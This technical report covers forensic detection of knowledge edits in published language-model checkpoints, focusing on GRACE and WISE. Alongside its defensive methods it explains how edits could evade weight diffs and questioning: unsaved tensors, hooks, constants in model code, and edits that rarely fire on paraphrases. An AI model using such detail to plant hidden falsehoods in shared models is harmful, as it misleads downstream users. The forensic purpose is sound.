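# Forensic Traces of Knowledge Editors That Leave Base Weights Untouched

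## What a published checkpoint contains and how it is compared with its base

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a large language model's output without retraining the model. Models learn facts from training text, and some of those facts go out of date. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on older text that completes the prompt "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with Boris Johnson. The editor has to make the model output Keir Starmer without changing its other outputs.

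Knowledge editors can insert falsehoods into a model. People share models as checkpoints, sets of files that anyone can download. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) notes that one line of Python uploads a model to the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for models, without validation or testing. A checkpoint often comes with a statement of its origin, for example that it is a copy of a well-known model. The obvious way to check this is to download the claimed base model and compare the weights. This comparison detects changes made by editors that overwrite some of the weights. Other editors attach something to the model and leave the original weights unchanged, so comparing those weights finds no difference.

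### Two families of editors

Most editors work on the feed-forward layer. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, represents each token of text as a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many editing papers use, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers (its hidden size). Its feed-forward layer expands each vector to 11,008 numbers (its inner size), and an output matrix reduces it back to 4,096. That matrix has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45.1 million.

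Liu and colleagues treat the output matrix W as a memory of keys and values. The expanded vector k is the key, which in the example represents the subject, the United Kingdom. The product v = Wk is the value, which encodes the attribute, here the name of the prime minister. A *parameter-modifying* editor changes the fact by computing a Δ such that (W + Δ)k equals the new value, while the keys of other facts still give nearly their old values. It then replaces W with W + Δ in the model.

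A *parameter-preserving* editor leaves W unchanged. When the input concerns the prime minister, an added component supplies the new value or the new text; for other inputs the layer computes Wk as before. The rule that decides between the two is called the router in this report. Liu and colleagues divide this family into methods that store edits in an external memory and inject them while the model runs, and methods that add trainable adapters to the transformer's layers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also separates editors that change weights from those that don't, with two classes on each side. The first two change weights either by a direct calculation like the one above or through a second network trained to propose the changes. The other two add parameters or a memory.

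Ren and colleagues also formally define the measures that editing papers report. Their definitions use a base model f₀, its edited successor f, and a list of edits, each with a prompt x and a wanted answer y. *Reliability* is the share of these prompts for which f's most probable answer is y. *Generalization* is the same share on paraphrases of the prompts, such as a question about who leads the British government. *Locality* is the share of unrelated prompts on which f and f₀ give the same output. Users want high locality, but it also makes an edited model hard to detect by questioning, since the model behaves like its base on nearly every prompt.

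Liu and colleagues credit parameter-preserving methods with high locality, but add that they slow the model down and handle large numbers of edits poorly. People accept these drawbacks mainly because weight edits can damage the model. Ren and colleagues applied a sequence of edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. ROME, a well-known weight editor, finished with 1% reliability, 0% generalization and 0% locality. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, reached 46%, 35% and 8%. SCR, a plain retrieval method that selects relevant stored knowledge and puts it in the prompt, reached 90%, 90% and 15.5%. The unedited model also scored 15.5% on locality. By the formal definition it should score 100%, because it is compared with itself, so the experiment evidently graded unrelated questions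 in some other way, and 15.5% indicates an edit without side effects.

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that edits cause damage by shifting the model's internal vectors too far relative to their normal variation along a given direction. The vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts them by an amount c along a direction whose singular value (a measure of the normal spread over n samples) is σ, the shift relative to normal is √n·|c|/σ. In block 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest, so a shift that is negligible in one direction is enormous in another. The correlations they report support the hypothesis unevenly. Across a sequence of edits, larger relative shifts correlated strongly with lower reliability for the weight editor MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) but not significantly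 for AlphaEdit (−0.20).

The case against weight editing is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. AlphaEdit left mathematical reasoning almost intact after 100 edits in the same study, and Liu and colleagues report that their own weight editor kept both its edits and its locality through 10,000 successive updates. The two papers score answers differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Ren and colleagues also count WISE and AdaLoRA, which add parameters to a model, among the "parameter-based" methods that did worse than retrieval. Their result therefore favours retrieval but is much weaker evidence about parameter-preserving editors as a family.

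Research on detecting edits has mostly not covered editors that leave base weights untouched. *Has this Fact been Edited?* excludes them on the ground that anyone can undo such an edit by removing the added module. But someone who has only downloaded the checkpoint may not know the module exists, and would first have to look for it in the files.

### The files of a checkpoint

A language model on the Hub is a folder. File names vary somewhat between publishers, but the usual contents are these:

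| Part | Usual file name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | `model-00001-of-00002.safetensors` and so on | The model's tensors (named arrays of numbers), split over several files because of their size |
| Index | `model.safetensors.index.json` | For each tensor name, the shard that holds it |
| Configuration | `config.json` | The model class, number of blocks, hidden and inner size, number format |
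| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | The vocabulary and the rules that turn text into token numbers |
| Adapter | `adapter_config.json`, `adapter_model.safetensors` | Small added matrices, the layers they attach to, and the name of the base model |
| Model code | `modeling_*.py` | Python classes for models that the standard library does not define |

Few checkpoints have all six. A small model fits in one weight file and needs no index. An adapter is often published without its base, so the folder holds only a few megabytes and the user downloads the base separately. Most checkpoints don't include model code. When one does, an entry in `config.json` normally links the model to the Python class that runs it.

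Any of these parts can change what the model outputs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code and tokenizer manipulation among the risks of the packaging stage. Comparing weight values addresses only the risk of tampered weights.

### What PyTorch puts in a state dict

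The weight files usually start out as a state dict. PyTorch, the library in which researchers write most language models, represents a model as a tree of Python objects called modules, which can hold data in several ways. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a module's state dict contains all of its parameters and persistent buffers. Parameters are the tensors that training adjusts. Buffers are tensors that the computation needs but training does not adjust. A programmer can keep a buffer out of the state dict by marking it as non-persistent.

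PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) illustrates the rule with a module that keeps a running average of its inputs. The code registers the average as a buffer, `mean`, and stores the decay factor, 0.9, as an ordinary attribute, `momentum`. Both numbers affect every output, but the printed state dict includes only `mean`.

A plain tensor assigned to a module as an ordinary attribute also goes unregistered, whereas a `Buffer` object is registered when assigned, according to PyTorch's *Buffer*. Ordinary Python lists do not register their contents either, but the special list type documented in PyTorch's *ParameterList* registers the parameters put into it. A reply in the forum thread *What's the difference between nn.ModuleList() and python list?* warns that modules kept in a plain list go unregistered, so their parameters are missing when a program asks the model for its parameters.

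Suppose that an editor needs to keep one replacement value for the prime minister, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Whether the vector reaches a published file depends on a choice that its programmer may have made without any thought of publication:

| Where the editor keeps the vector | In the state dict | In a saved copy of the whole model object |
|---|---|---|
| Registered parameter | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent buffer | Yes | Yes |
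| Non-persistent buffer | No | Yes |
| Plain tensor attribute | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Python list | No | Yes |

If the vector is not in the published files, anyone who loads them gets a model without the edit, so a "no" in the middle column does not mean that the edit is well hidden. The edit survives only if the publisher ships the vector in another form, with code that puts it back.

PyTorch's *Module* documents an exception to the rule. If a module's author writes a method called `get_extra_state`, PyTorch adds whatever it returns to the state dict. Behaviour can also depend on hooks, which are functions rather than stored data. They run just before or after a module and may replace its input or output. A programmer can attach a hook to someone else's module without changing the module's code. A hook could serve as a router, and it adds no parameter or buffer to the state dict.

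### Pickled objects and safetensors

A state dict is a table in memory, and there are two common ways to write it to disk. One is PyTorch's `torch.save`, which uses pickle, Python's general mechanism for turning objects into bytes. Pickle can save a state dict or the whole model object, including its plain attributes and lists, which is why the right-hand column of the table above reads "yes" throughout. When it saves the whole model, it stores the names and locations of the model's classes but not their source code, so the recipient needs the code as well. PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict.

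Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so the Hub displays the list of Python imports in every pickled file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only plain tensors and a few simple types. An examiner can still learn a lot from a pickled model object. One PyTorch function lists, without loading the file, the classes and functions it refers to outside an approved set. An editor's own wrapper class would normally be on that list, though the function can miss types that the file constructs during loading. The archive may also contain numbers that belong to no named tensor. In one of PyTorch's examples, a program saves a five-number slice of a longer tensor, and the file contains all 999 numbers of the original.

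Safetensors is a much narrower format. *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says Hugging Face developed it so that people could share weights without the risk of running a stranger's code. According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header is readable text that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The raw numbers follow. The format has no place for a Python list, class or function, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* accordingly describes it as free of executable content. The header can also include a free-text metadata entry, which normally holds something such as the name of the framework.

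The safetensors layout lets an examiner inspect a model without downloading its weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to request the first eight bytes of a remote file, read the header's length from them, and then request only the header. In the documentation's GPT-2 example, one tensor has 768 32-bit entries and runs from position 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. That is 3,072 bytes, or four bytes per entry, so an examiner can check the tensor's listed size and format against its positions.

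### The comparison in four steps

A full comparison of a checkpoint with its claimed base goes from the easy checks to the laborious ones. Steps 1, 2 and 4 make up the architecture diff, and step 3 is the weight diff.

The examiner first lists the files in the checkpoint and base folders and notes any that only one folder has. An adapter file, extra weight file or Python file that the base lacks needs an explanation. The examiner then compares cryptographic hashes, such as SHA-256, of the files that both folders have. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, and in practice two different files never share one.

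If a shard has the same hash as the corresponding shard of the base, every tensor name, shape and value in it is identical to the original. The match is not evidence about the rest of the folder. The index may direct the loader to another file for some tensors, the configuration may name a different model class, and an adapter or model code may change the result computed with the original weights. A publisher could copy every shard of LLaMA-2-7B byte for byte and add an editor to the same folder, and every shard would still pass the hash check.

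A mismatched hash is also weak evidence. The hash changes if the publisher splits the same tensors across a different number of files, converts them to another number format, or edits the metadata text in the header. It also changes if the publisher adds an editor's tensors to an existing shard, even if the base weights in that shard are untouched. In all these cases, the examiner has to open the file.

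In the second step, the examiner compares tensor names and shapes, which requires only the file headers. For LLaMA-2-7B, these take up some tens of kilobytes, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the weights. The examiner sorts the names into those that occur only in the base, only in the checkpoint, or in both. A registered codebook, adapter or copied matrix appears under a new name, and its shape often suggests what it is. For example, a second 4,096 by 11,008 tensor in one block of a LLaMA-2-7B derivative looks like a second output matrix.

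Some differences in tensor names are not suspicious. For example, older LLaMA conversions include a small buffer of position frequencies in each block that later versions of the software no longer save. Renaming causes more trouble, because a program that compares tensors by name will skip a matrix whose name has changed. This happens with some editors that replace a layer with a wrapper containing the original layer, which puts the original matrix under a longer name. An examiner can find such matrices by hashing each tensor separately and matching those with unmatched names by content.

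**Step 3 compares tensor values.** For every name that both checkpoints have, the examiner subtracts one tensor from the other, after converting them to the same number format if necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model changes most tensors a little, while a parameter-modifying editor tends to leave a more distinctive pattern. ROME changes a single matrix and leaves a difference of zero in every other tensor. Its Δ is the product of one column and one row. In LLaMA-2-7B's output matrix, such a change can affect all 45.1 million entries, but 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 numbers describe it completely, apart from rounding. A parameter-preserving editor leaves a difference of zero in every shared tensor, so this step alone cannot distinguish its checkpoint from an unedited copy of the base.

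**Step 4: configuration and code.** The examiner compares the configuration field by field, then the tokenizer files, and reads any Python code in the folder. This step is the slowest and the hardest to automate because the examiner has to work out what the code does. New tensors found in step 2 usually have matching configuration or code, since standard model classes do not use tensors they do not define. But code can also contain an edit that leaves no trace in the weight files. The replacement vector for the prime minister takes up about eight kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and a programmer could write it into a Python file as a constant or load it from a small file with an innocuous name. An edit stored as text and inserted into the prompt takes a single line.

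## GRACE: a codebook of stored activations

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) stores its edits in a codebook, a list of vectors attached to one layer of the model. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (*Aging with GRACE*, 2022) designed it for owners of deployed models who want to correct mistakes one at a time as users run into them. Each correction requires only the failed prompt and the right answer. GRACE freezes all base weights before the first edit.

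### How GRACE makes and retrieves an edit

Each codebook entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key and value are activations, the vectors that pass between layers while the model processes text. The key is the input that the chosen layer received for the failed prompt. The value is a vector that GRACE substitutes for the layer's output. The radius ε sets how close another input must be to the key to receive the same replacement.

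Suppose the chosen layer is the output matrix W in one block of LLaMA-2-7B, and the model should complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with Keir Starmer. When the model reads the prompt, W receives a vector of 11,008 numbers for the last token, "is". GRACE copies this vector into the codebook as the key. The value has 4,096 numbers, like any output of W. Liu and colleagues use the terms key and value for the same kinds of vector, but a weight editor changes W to map the key to the value, while GRACE stores both in the codebook.

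When a later input h arrives at the layer, GRACE computes its Euclidean distance to every key and picks the nearest one, kᵢ. The output is then

- vᵢ, if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ
- Wh, the layer's ordinary output, otherwise.

GRACE uses only this rule for routing. In text-generating models, it applies the rule only to the last token of the prompt. One replacement vector must therefore be enough to produce the entire answer, as later blocks pass its effect on to the tokens that follow. In classifiers, Hartvigsen and colleagues copy the value to every token.

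GRACE trains only the value and keeps the key fixed. The value starts either as random numbers between 0 and 1 or as the layer's original output for the prompt. GRACE then runs the prompt through the model with the value in place, measures how improbable the wanted answer is, and adjusts the value by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. Hartvigsen and colleagues repeat this 100 times, but on two of their three tasks they stop early once the model gives the right answer.

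A new entry starts with a default radius, ε_init. Before adding one, GRACE checks whether the new entry's radius would overlap that of the nearest existing entry, which happens when the distance between them is at most the sum of the two radii. With a default of 1.0 and an existing entry that still has that radius, three things can happen:

| New edit | What GRACE does | Radii afterwards |
|---|---|---|
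| 2.5 away from the old key | Adds an entry | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| 1.5 away, same answer | Expands the old entry and adds none | 2.0 |
| 1.5 away, different answer | Splits: shrinks the old entry and adds a new one | 0.75 and 0.75 |

Expanding a key's radius by ε_init always covers the new prompt, because GRACE only expands when the prompt's distance from the key is no more than the old radius plus ε_init. A split sets each key's radius to half the distance between the two keys, so every key stays inside its own radius.

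However, splitting can undo an earlier edit. For example, the expanded entry in the second row now serves two prompts, one at the key and one 1.5 away. If an edit with a different answer arrives 1.0 away from the key, the split cuts the old entry's radius from 2.0 to 0.5. The prompt 1.5 away then falls outside the radius, and its edit no longer works.

### How large the codebook grows

The number of keys depends on how many edits can share one. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a small T5 model that answers questions, a BERT model they trained to sort US Supreme Court documents by topic (the SCOTUS task), and the text generator GPT2-XL. Each GPT2-XL edit replaced an invented sentence in a biography with the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia.

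| Model and task | Edits | Keys | Edits per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, zsRE questions | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 |
| BERT, SCOTUS | 381 | 252 | 1.51 |
| GPT2-XL, hallucination | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 |

An appendix to the paper gives 375 edits for SCOTUS. Much of the compression on zsRE comes from the choice of edits, which were 200 questions in five phrasings each. A method that matches rephrased questions to the same key needs at most 200 keys for these 1,000 edits, and questions with the same answer can also share a key. On the hallucination task, every answer was a different sentence, and nearly every edit needed its own key.

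Each entry stores a key, a value and a single number for the radius. In T5 that is 1,024 + 512 + 1 = 1,537 numbers, so 137 entries hold 210,569 numbers, equal to 0.35% of the model's parameter count.

An examiner of LLaMA-2-7B should look for GRACE's tensors in every block, because the editor can wrap different layers. In zjunlp's *EasyEdit* demo, a public demonstration of a widely used editing toolkit, the GRACE settings folder has a file for GPT-2 but none for LLaMA. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared GRACE with their own editor and edited `model.layers[27].mlp.down_proj.weight`, the output matrix W of the 28th of the 32 blocks (numbering starts at zero). Hartvigsen and colleagues wrapped the 36th block of GPT2-XL, at the matrix that expands the vector. For T5, their appendix names one block in one place and a different block in another.

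With W as the wrapped layer, 1,000 entries have 11,008,000 numbers in their keys, 4,096,000 in their values, and 1,000 radii. At 16 bits per number, the keys take up 22 megabytes and the values take up 8, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the model. Assuming one key per edit is reasonable because Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 separate zsRE records, not several phrasings of the same questions.

### What the EasyEdit code registers

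Most people who apply GRACE to a recent model will probably not write their own version. EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit from Zhejiang University's zjunlp research group, added the method in December 2023. The group's Hugging Face Hub demo, *EasyEdit* (2024), includes the source code, with commits from March and June 2024. The details below are based on reading that code and on PyTorch's registration rules. EasyEdit had a major upgrade in July 2026, and later versions may use different names in the code.

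The code defines two classes. `GRACEAdapter` wraps the edited layer and contains the codebook and the router. `GRACE` wraps the whole model and runs the training. Creating a `GRACE` object freezes every parameter, then replaces `down_proj` in its block with an adapter of the same name.

The adapter stores the original layer as `layer`, a registered module, and then assigns that layer's matrix to its own attribute `weight`. Because the matrix is a parameter, PyTorch registers it again under the second name. The adapter also registers a full copy of the layer as `original_layer` so that a reset function can restore the layer. EasyEdit announced this rollback feature for GRACE in March 2024. An older version of the class, commented out in the same file, does not make this copy.

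After 1,000 edits, the state dict of the edited LLaMA-2-7B would contain these four tensors, all with names that begin `model.layers.27.mlp.down_proj.`:

| Rest of the name | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `weight` | 4,096 × 11,008 | The base matrix, under its original name |
| `layer.weight` | 4,096 × 11,008 | The same matrix under a second name |
| `original_layer.weight` | 4,096 × 11,008 | A separate copy of the matrix |
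| `values` | 1,000 × 4,096 | The trained replacement vectors |

The adapter takes over both the layer's name and its `weight` attribute, so the base matrix keeps the exact name it has in an unedited LLaMA-2-7B, and a weight diff for that matrix is zero. Comparing tensor names immediately reveals the other three tensors, although saving tools differ in how they treat two names for one tensor.

The largest trace is the spare copy of the matrix, with 45.1 million entries, eleven times as many as the `values` tensor. EasyEdit includes this copy to make edits easier to undo, and it contains no information about the edits themselves. The smaller `values` tensor is more informative. Its shape, listed in the file header, gives the number of codebook entries. There were at least that many edits, because an edit that expands an existing entry adds no row. The number format may also be a clue. If the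 values start as random numbers, the code creates them at PyTorch's default precision, normally 32 bits, even if the model's other tensors use 16.

A user might instead export the `GRACE` object that wraps the model. Every base tensor's name then gains the prefix `model.`, so a program that matches exact names finds no tensors in common with the base. The feed-forward layer of block 27 also appears a second time under `edit_module.`, because the object keeps a reference to that layer and PyTorch registers it as a module. One more copy of W appears as `original_layer.weight`.

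The keys, radii and labels are missing from both exports. The code creates the values as an `nn.Parameter`, which PyTorch registers, but it stores the keys and radii (`epsilons`) as plain tensors and the labels (`key_labels`), which are the wanted answers, in a Python list. By the state-dict rule, PyTorch doesn't save the keys, radii or labels. The programmer had to make the values a parameter so that the optimizer would train them, and had no such reason to register the rest.

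The values have no effect without the keys. A standard LLaMA class has no place for the values, and installing EasyEdit, rebuilding the adapter and loading `values` into it does not restore the edit. Outside training, the adapter first checks whether it has any keys and returns the original layer's output if it has none. An ordinary state-dict export of a GRACE-edited model therefore contains a visible trace of editing but behaves like the base model.

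Registering the keys as a buffer is not enough to publish a working edit. The adapter looks for the keys among its plain attributes, but PyTorch keeps buffers elsewhere, so the code would treat the codebook as empty. The publisher also has to change this check, or else ship the keys and radii in a separate file with code that restores them. Either way, the checkpoint needs custom model code and about 22 megabytes of keys for 1,000 edits, and the architecture diff would reveal both.

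### Recovering the edits

Hartvigsen and colleagues present the codebook as a safeguard. They concede that people could use any editor for harm, for example to make a model more hateful, but point out that it is hard to trace edits in overwritten weights, while anyone can detach a GRACE codebook and inspect it. How much of this advantage reaches a stranger who downloads the model depends on the export:

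| Part of the codebook | State dict | Pickled model object |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Yes | Yes |
| Keys and radii | No | Yes |
| Wanted answers, as token numbers | No | Yes |
| Settings, such as the default radius | No | Yes |
| Code that runs the router | No | No, only the name and location of its class |

A pickled model object is the best case for the examiner. Its labels are the token numbers of the wanted answers, so the examiner can turn them back into text with the model's own tokenizer. The examiner can also work out how long each prompt was, because the code expects a label to begin with one −100 for every prompt token. This is the conventional value for telling PyTorch to leave a position out of the loss. If the prime minister prompt has nine tokens, its label is nine entries of −100 followed by the numbers for "Keir Starmer". GRACE appends new entries at the end of the list, so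 the list also shows the order in which they were added.

An examiner can infer some of the codebook's history from the radii. If an entry's radius is at the default value, GRACE never expanded or split that entry. Two entries with almost the same unusual radius, equal to half the distance between their keys, probably came from a split. The examiner can therefore see which inserted answers collided with others, as well as the answers themselves.

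A state dict contains only the values, which take more work to read. In LLaMA, each block adds the output of its feed-forward layer to a running vector for the token, and the following blocks work on the sum. An examiner could load a clean copy of the base model, give it a neutral prompt such as "The answer is", replace the output of `down_proj` in block 27 at the last token with one row of `values`, and let the remaining four blocks run. The model's most probable next tokens are then a guess at the stored answer, and a good one if the same answer appears after several unrelated prompts.

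This may work at least some of the time, because GRACE trains every value solely to make the later blocks produce one particular answer. Wang and colleagues trained their values with a learning rate of 1.0, and the optimizer in the code, Adam, can change every number in the vector by about that much at each step. After dozens of steps, a value may be much larger than the layer's normal output and so strongly affect the later blocks. But GRACE trains a value in the context of one prompt, whose running vector also contributes to the result, so on a different prompt the answer may come out garbled or not at all. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that an inspector can see which predictions stem from each value. Their inspection experiment tested which entry's radius unseen questions fell into, which requires the keys, so it is little evidence that a `values` tensor can be read on its own.

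Keys are the hardest part to turn back into text, because each is a single vector from late in the network that mixes information from the whole prompt. But a guess is easy to check. GRACE left the base weights alone, so the examiner can run any candidate prompt through the clean base model and get the same activation that the editor received, apart from rounding. A distance near zero to one of the keys confirms the prompt word for word. Testing a list of a hundred thousand questions against 1,000 keys takes one partial run of the model per question. The labels can make the list much shorter. For example, if a label decodes to "Keir Starmer" and the prompt had nine tokens, there are few questions to try.

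This test is weaker under one of EasyEdit's two settings for expanding an entry. The first setting increases the radius until it just reaches the new prompt. The second also moves the key to the midpoint between its old position and the new prompt, so no prompt matches the key exactly anymore. The radius still shows roughly how far the original prompts are from the key.

### Why benchmarks and paraphrased questions miss the edits

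Without access to the files, an examiner can only question the model. Wang and colleagues tested GRACE on LLaMA-2-7B with zsRE edits and measured how it behaved after increasingly long sequences:

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

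With locality at 1.00, the edited model would score the same as the base model on an ordinary benchmark, because almost all of the benchmark's questions are unrelated to the edits.

Paraphrased questions rarely reveal an edit. After 1,000 edits, the model gave the edited answer to 93% of the original prompts and 8% of the paraphrases. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 100% and 2%. Someone who suspects an edit about the British prime minister and asks "Who leads the British government?" will most likely get the base model's answer and conclude that there is no edit.

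Wang and colleagues traced the failure by following 15 edits. Paraphrases fell outside the nearest key's radius, so the router sent them to the original layer. The researchers tried default radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 without success. Conflicts between answers made the radii shrink exponentially as the edits continued, so even a very large default ended up small. They attribute the failure to the last token's activation being a poor summary of a question's meaning in a text-generating model. If they are right, changes that leave the question intact, such as wrapping it in a chat template, could also move the activation out of range.

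The EasyEdit code may make the shrinking worse. To decide whether two edits have the same answer, it compares the averages of their labels, which include a −100 for every prompt token. If the answer has m tokens whose IDs sum to S, and the prompt has n tokens, the average is (S − 100n)/(n + m). This average falls with each added prompt token, so two phrasings of one question with the same answer but different lengths never match. The code then splits their entries when, under GRACE's rules, it should expand one. This flaw can explain only part of the low scores, because Wang and colleagues inserted each fact in a single phrasing and used the paraphrases only in the test.

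The missed keys do not fully explain the table either. If every paraphrase went to the original layer, generalization should equal the unedited model's accuracy, which Wang and colleagues put at 0.36 on this dataset. Generalization is 0.36 after one edit but falls to 0.08 after 1,000. Either some paraphrases trigger the wrong entry and return another edit's answer, or generalization and the unedited model's accuracy were scored differently. The perfect locality makes different scoring more likely. If some paraphrases do trigger the wrong entry, an examiner could expose some edits by comparing the edited model's answers with the base model's, even when the paraphrase fails to bring out the inserted fact.

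GRACE is easier to notice in other kinds of model. In T5, whose encoder reads the whole question before the model starts to answer, rephrased questions often land near the right key. With a default radius of only 0.1, 60% of the unseen phrasings eventually fell within some entry's radius, but this took a codebook with 547 entries. In the SCOTUS experiment, the codebook also affected documents it shouldn't have, and BERT's accuracy on the cases it had handled well before editing dropped from 0.99 to 0.81. A benchmark would show that this model had changed. The near-invisibility in Wang and colleagues' results is therefore a property of GRACE in text generators like LLaMA and Mistral, which are also the models that people mostly share today.

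GRACE edits work less well when the answer is long. On the biography task, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 27.4 on the correct sentences. After 600 GRACE edits it scored 9.34, compared with 3.12 for their own editor, and locality remained at 1.00. They suspect that a single vector has too little capacity for a long text. A publisher can reliably plant a name or a date with GRACE, but a whole paragraph is more likely to differ from the intended text.

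The scores may also overstate GRACE's performance. EasyEdit originally graded edits by teacher forcing, where the grader supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks only whether the model gets the next token right. In March 2025, the toolkit added the evaluation method from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, a paper on how editors perform in realistic conditions, to better match real use. Wang and colleagues' results predate this change. A stricter grader would probably lower the reliability scores, since the model would have to write the whole answer unaided, but it would not make paraphrased questions more likely to retrieve the edits.

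Even the exact prompt can fail to trigger an edit if the examiner loads a pickled EasyEdit model and calls the inner model directly. The adapter stores a token position, `key_id`, and compares only the activation at that position with its keys. The `generate` function of the outer `GRACE` object resets `key_id` before every prompt so that the adapter uses the last token. A direct call skips the reset, so the adapter uses the position left over from the previous prompt or the last edit. If that was the ninth token and the new prompt has twelve, the adapter compares the wrong activation with its keys and finds no match. Setting `key_id` to −1 before each prompt avoids the problem.

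Slower inference can be another sign of GRACE. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that an edited T5 with 60 million parameters took 1.32 times as long per input as the unedited model. This ratio stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares the input with all keys at once. In a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks, a search at one layer would probably take up a much smaller share of the total time, and an examiner without an unedited copy running on the same machine could easily miss the slowdown.

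## WISE and its successors: an edited copy of one layer

A GRACE edit rarely works on a reworded question, because the codebook matches only activations very close to a stored one. Wang and colleagues designed WISE to carry edits over to paraphrases without losing locality. WISE copies the output matrix of one feed-forward layer, trains the copy on the edits, and leaves the original unchanged. A router sends inputs that concern an edit through the copy, called the side memory, and all other inputs through the original. The added tensor closely resembles one in the base model, and an examiner can use that resemblance to extract the edits.

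### The copy and its router

In LLaMA-2-7B, WISE copies the same matrix W in block 27 that was used in the GRACE comparison. The copy is W′, and the difference between the two, D = W′ − W, is zero everywhere before the first edit. Wang and colleagues tried several depths and chose a block in the later part of the network. Copies in the first two blocks or the last one did badly, with locality as low as 0.096, while a copy in block 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalization with perfect locality.

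The router compares the two matrices' outputs. For an input vector a, the original produces Wa and the copy produces W′a. The routing score is the length of the difference, ‖W′a − Wa‖ = ‖Da‖. A high score means that training has changed the layer's output a lot for this input. If the score exceeds a stored threshold ε, the layer outputs W′a; otherwise it outputs Wa.

Ordinary training would not reliably give edited prompts high scores and other prompts low ones, so WISE trains for this directly. It pairs the edited prompt, with score sₑ, with an unrelated text, with score sᵤ, and adds a margin loss to the usual loss for the wanted answer:

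L = max(0, sᵤ − 5) + max(0, 20 − sₑ) + max(0, 10 − (sₑ − sᵤ))

At the start both scores are zero, so the loss is 0 + 20 + 10 = 30. The loss reaches zero once the edited prompt scores at least 20 and the unrelated text at most 5. The gap between the scores is then at least 15, so the last term matters only until the other two goals are met.

During editing, WISE records the lowest score of any edited prompt and uses it as the threshold ε. If ε is 14, a question about the British prime minister that scores 22 goes through the edited copy, and a question about baking that scores 3 goes through the original layer.

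The margin loss makes the edits somewhat less effective. When Wang and colleagues removed it, reliability after 1,000 edits rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79, but locality fell from 1.00 to 0.72. A publisher who cares more about making the edits work than about hiding them could omit the loss, and the model would then differ from its base on more than a quarter of unrelated prompts.

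### Shards, masks and merging

Later edits would overwrite earlier ones if WISE trained them all into the same entries of W′, so it divides the edits into groups, called shards, and trains each shard on its own copy of the matrix. A random mask on each copy lets gradient descent change only a fixed share of the entries. The main experiments use two shards, and each mask leaves 20% of the matrix trainable, about 9 million entries. Wang and colleagues conclude from their tests that this many entries can hold at least 500 edits.

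WISE then merges the two copies with TIES, a method for combining models that started from the same weights. TIES takes each copy's difference from W and drops the smallest changes. For each entry, it then finds whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total in magnitude, and averages only the changes with that sign. If the shards changed an entry by +0.004 and +0.002, the merged change is +0.003. If they changed it by +0.004 and −0.001, the merged change is +0.004 because the positive total is larger. If only one shard changed the entry, TIES keeps that change.

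In a test with 100 edits, TIES gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for plain averaging. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to shards that change the same entry in opposite directions. Plain averaging also halves every change that only one shard made, which seems likely to be another cause. With two masks of 20%, only one shard changes eight ninths of the changed entries.

*WISE-Merge* repeats this process and always ends up with one copy. *WISE-Retrieve* keeps several copies, computes a routing score for each, and uses the highest-scoring copy if its score is above the threshold. After 3,000 edits on LLaMA-2-7B, the three measures averaged 0.71 for WISE-Merge and 0.73 for WISE-Retrieve. WISE-Retrieve would have reached 0.82 if it had always picked the right copy, but it did so only about 60% of the time. Training each new copy to stay inactive on a few older edits raised that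 rate to almost 88%.

### Subtracting the twin

Suppose a publisher distributes LLaMA-2-7B with a WISE-Merge copy as a registered tensor. When the examiner compares tensor names, they find an extra tensor of 4,096 × 11,008. The base model has 32 tensors of that shape, one output matrix per block. The examiner subtracts each of them from the new tensor. Most entries of the result are exactly zero for block 27, while only a few are zero, by coincidence, for the other 31 blocks.

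Each mask leaves an entry closed with probability 0.8, so both leave it closed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives the share of zeros.

| Entries of the copy | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Closed in both masks, equal to the base | 64% | 28.9 million |
| Open in one mask | 32% | 14.4 million |
| Open in both masks | 4% | 1.8 million |

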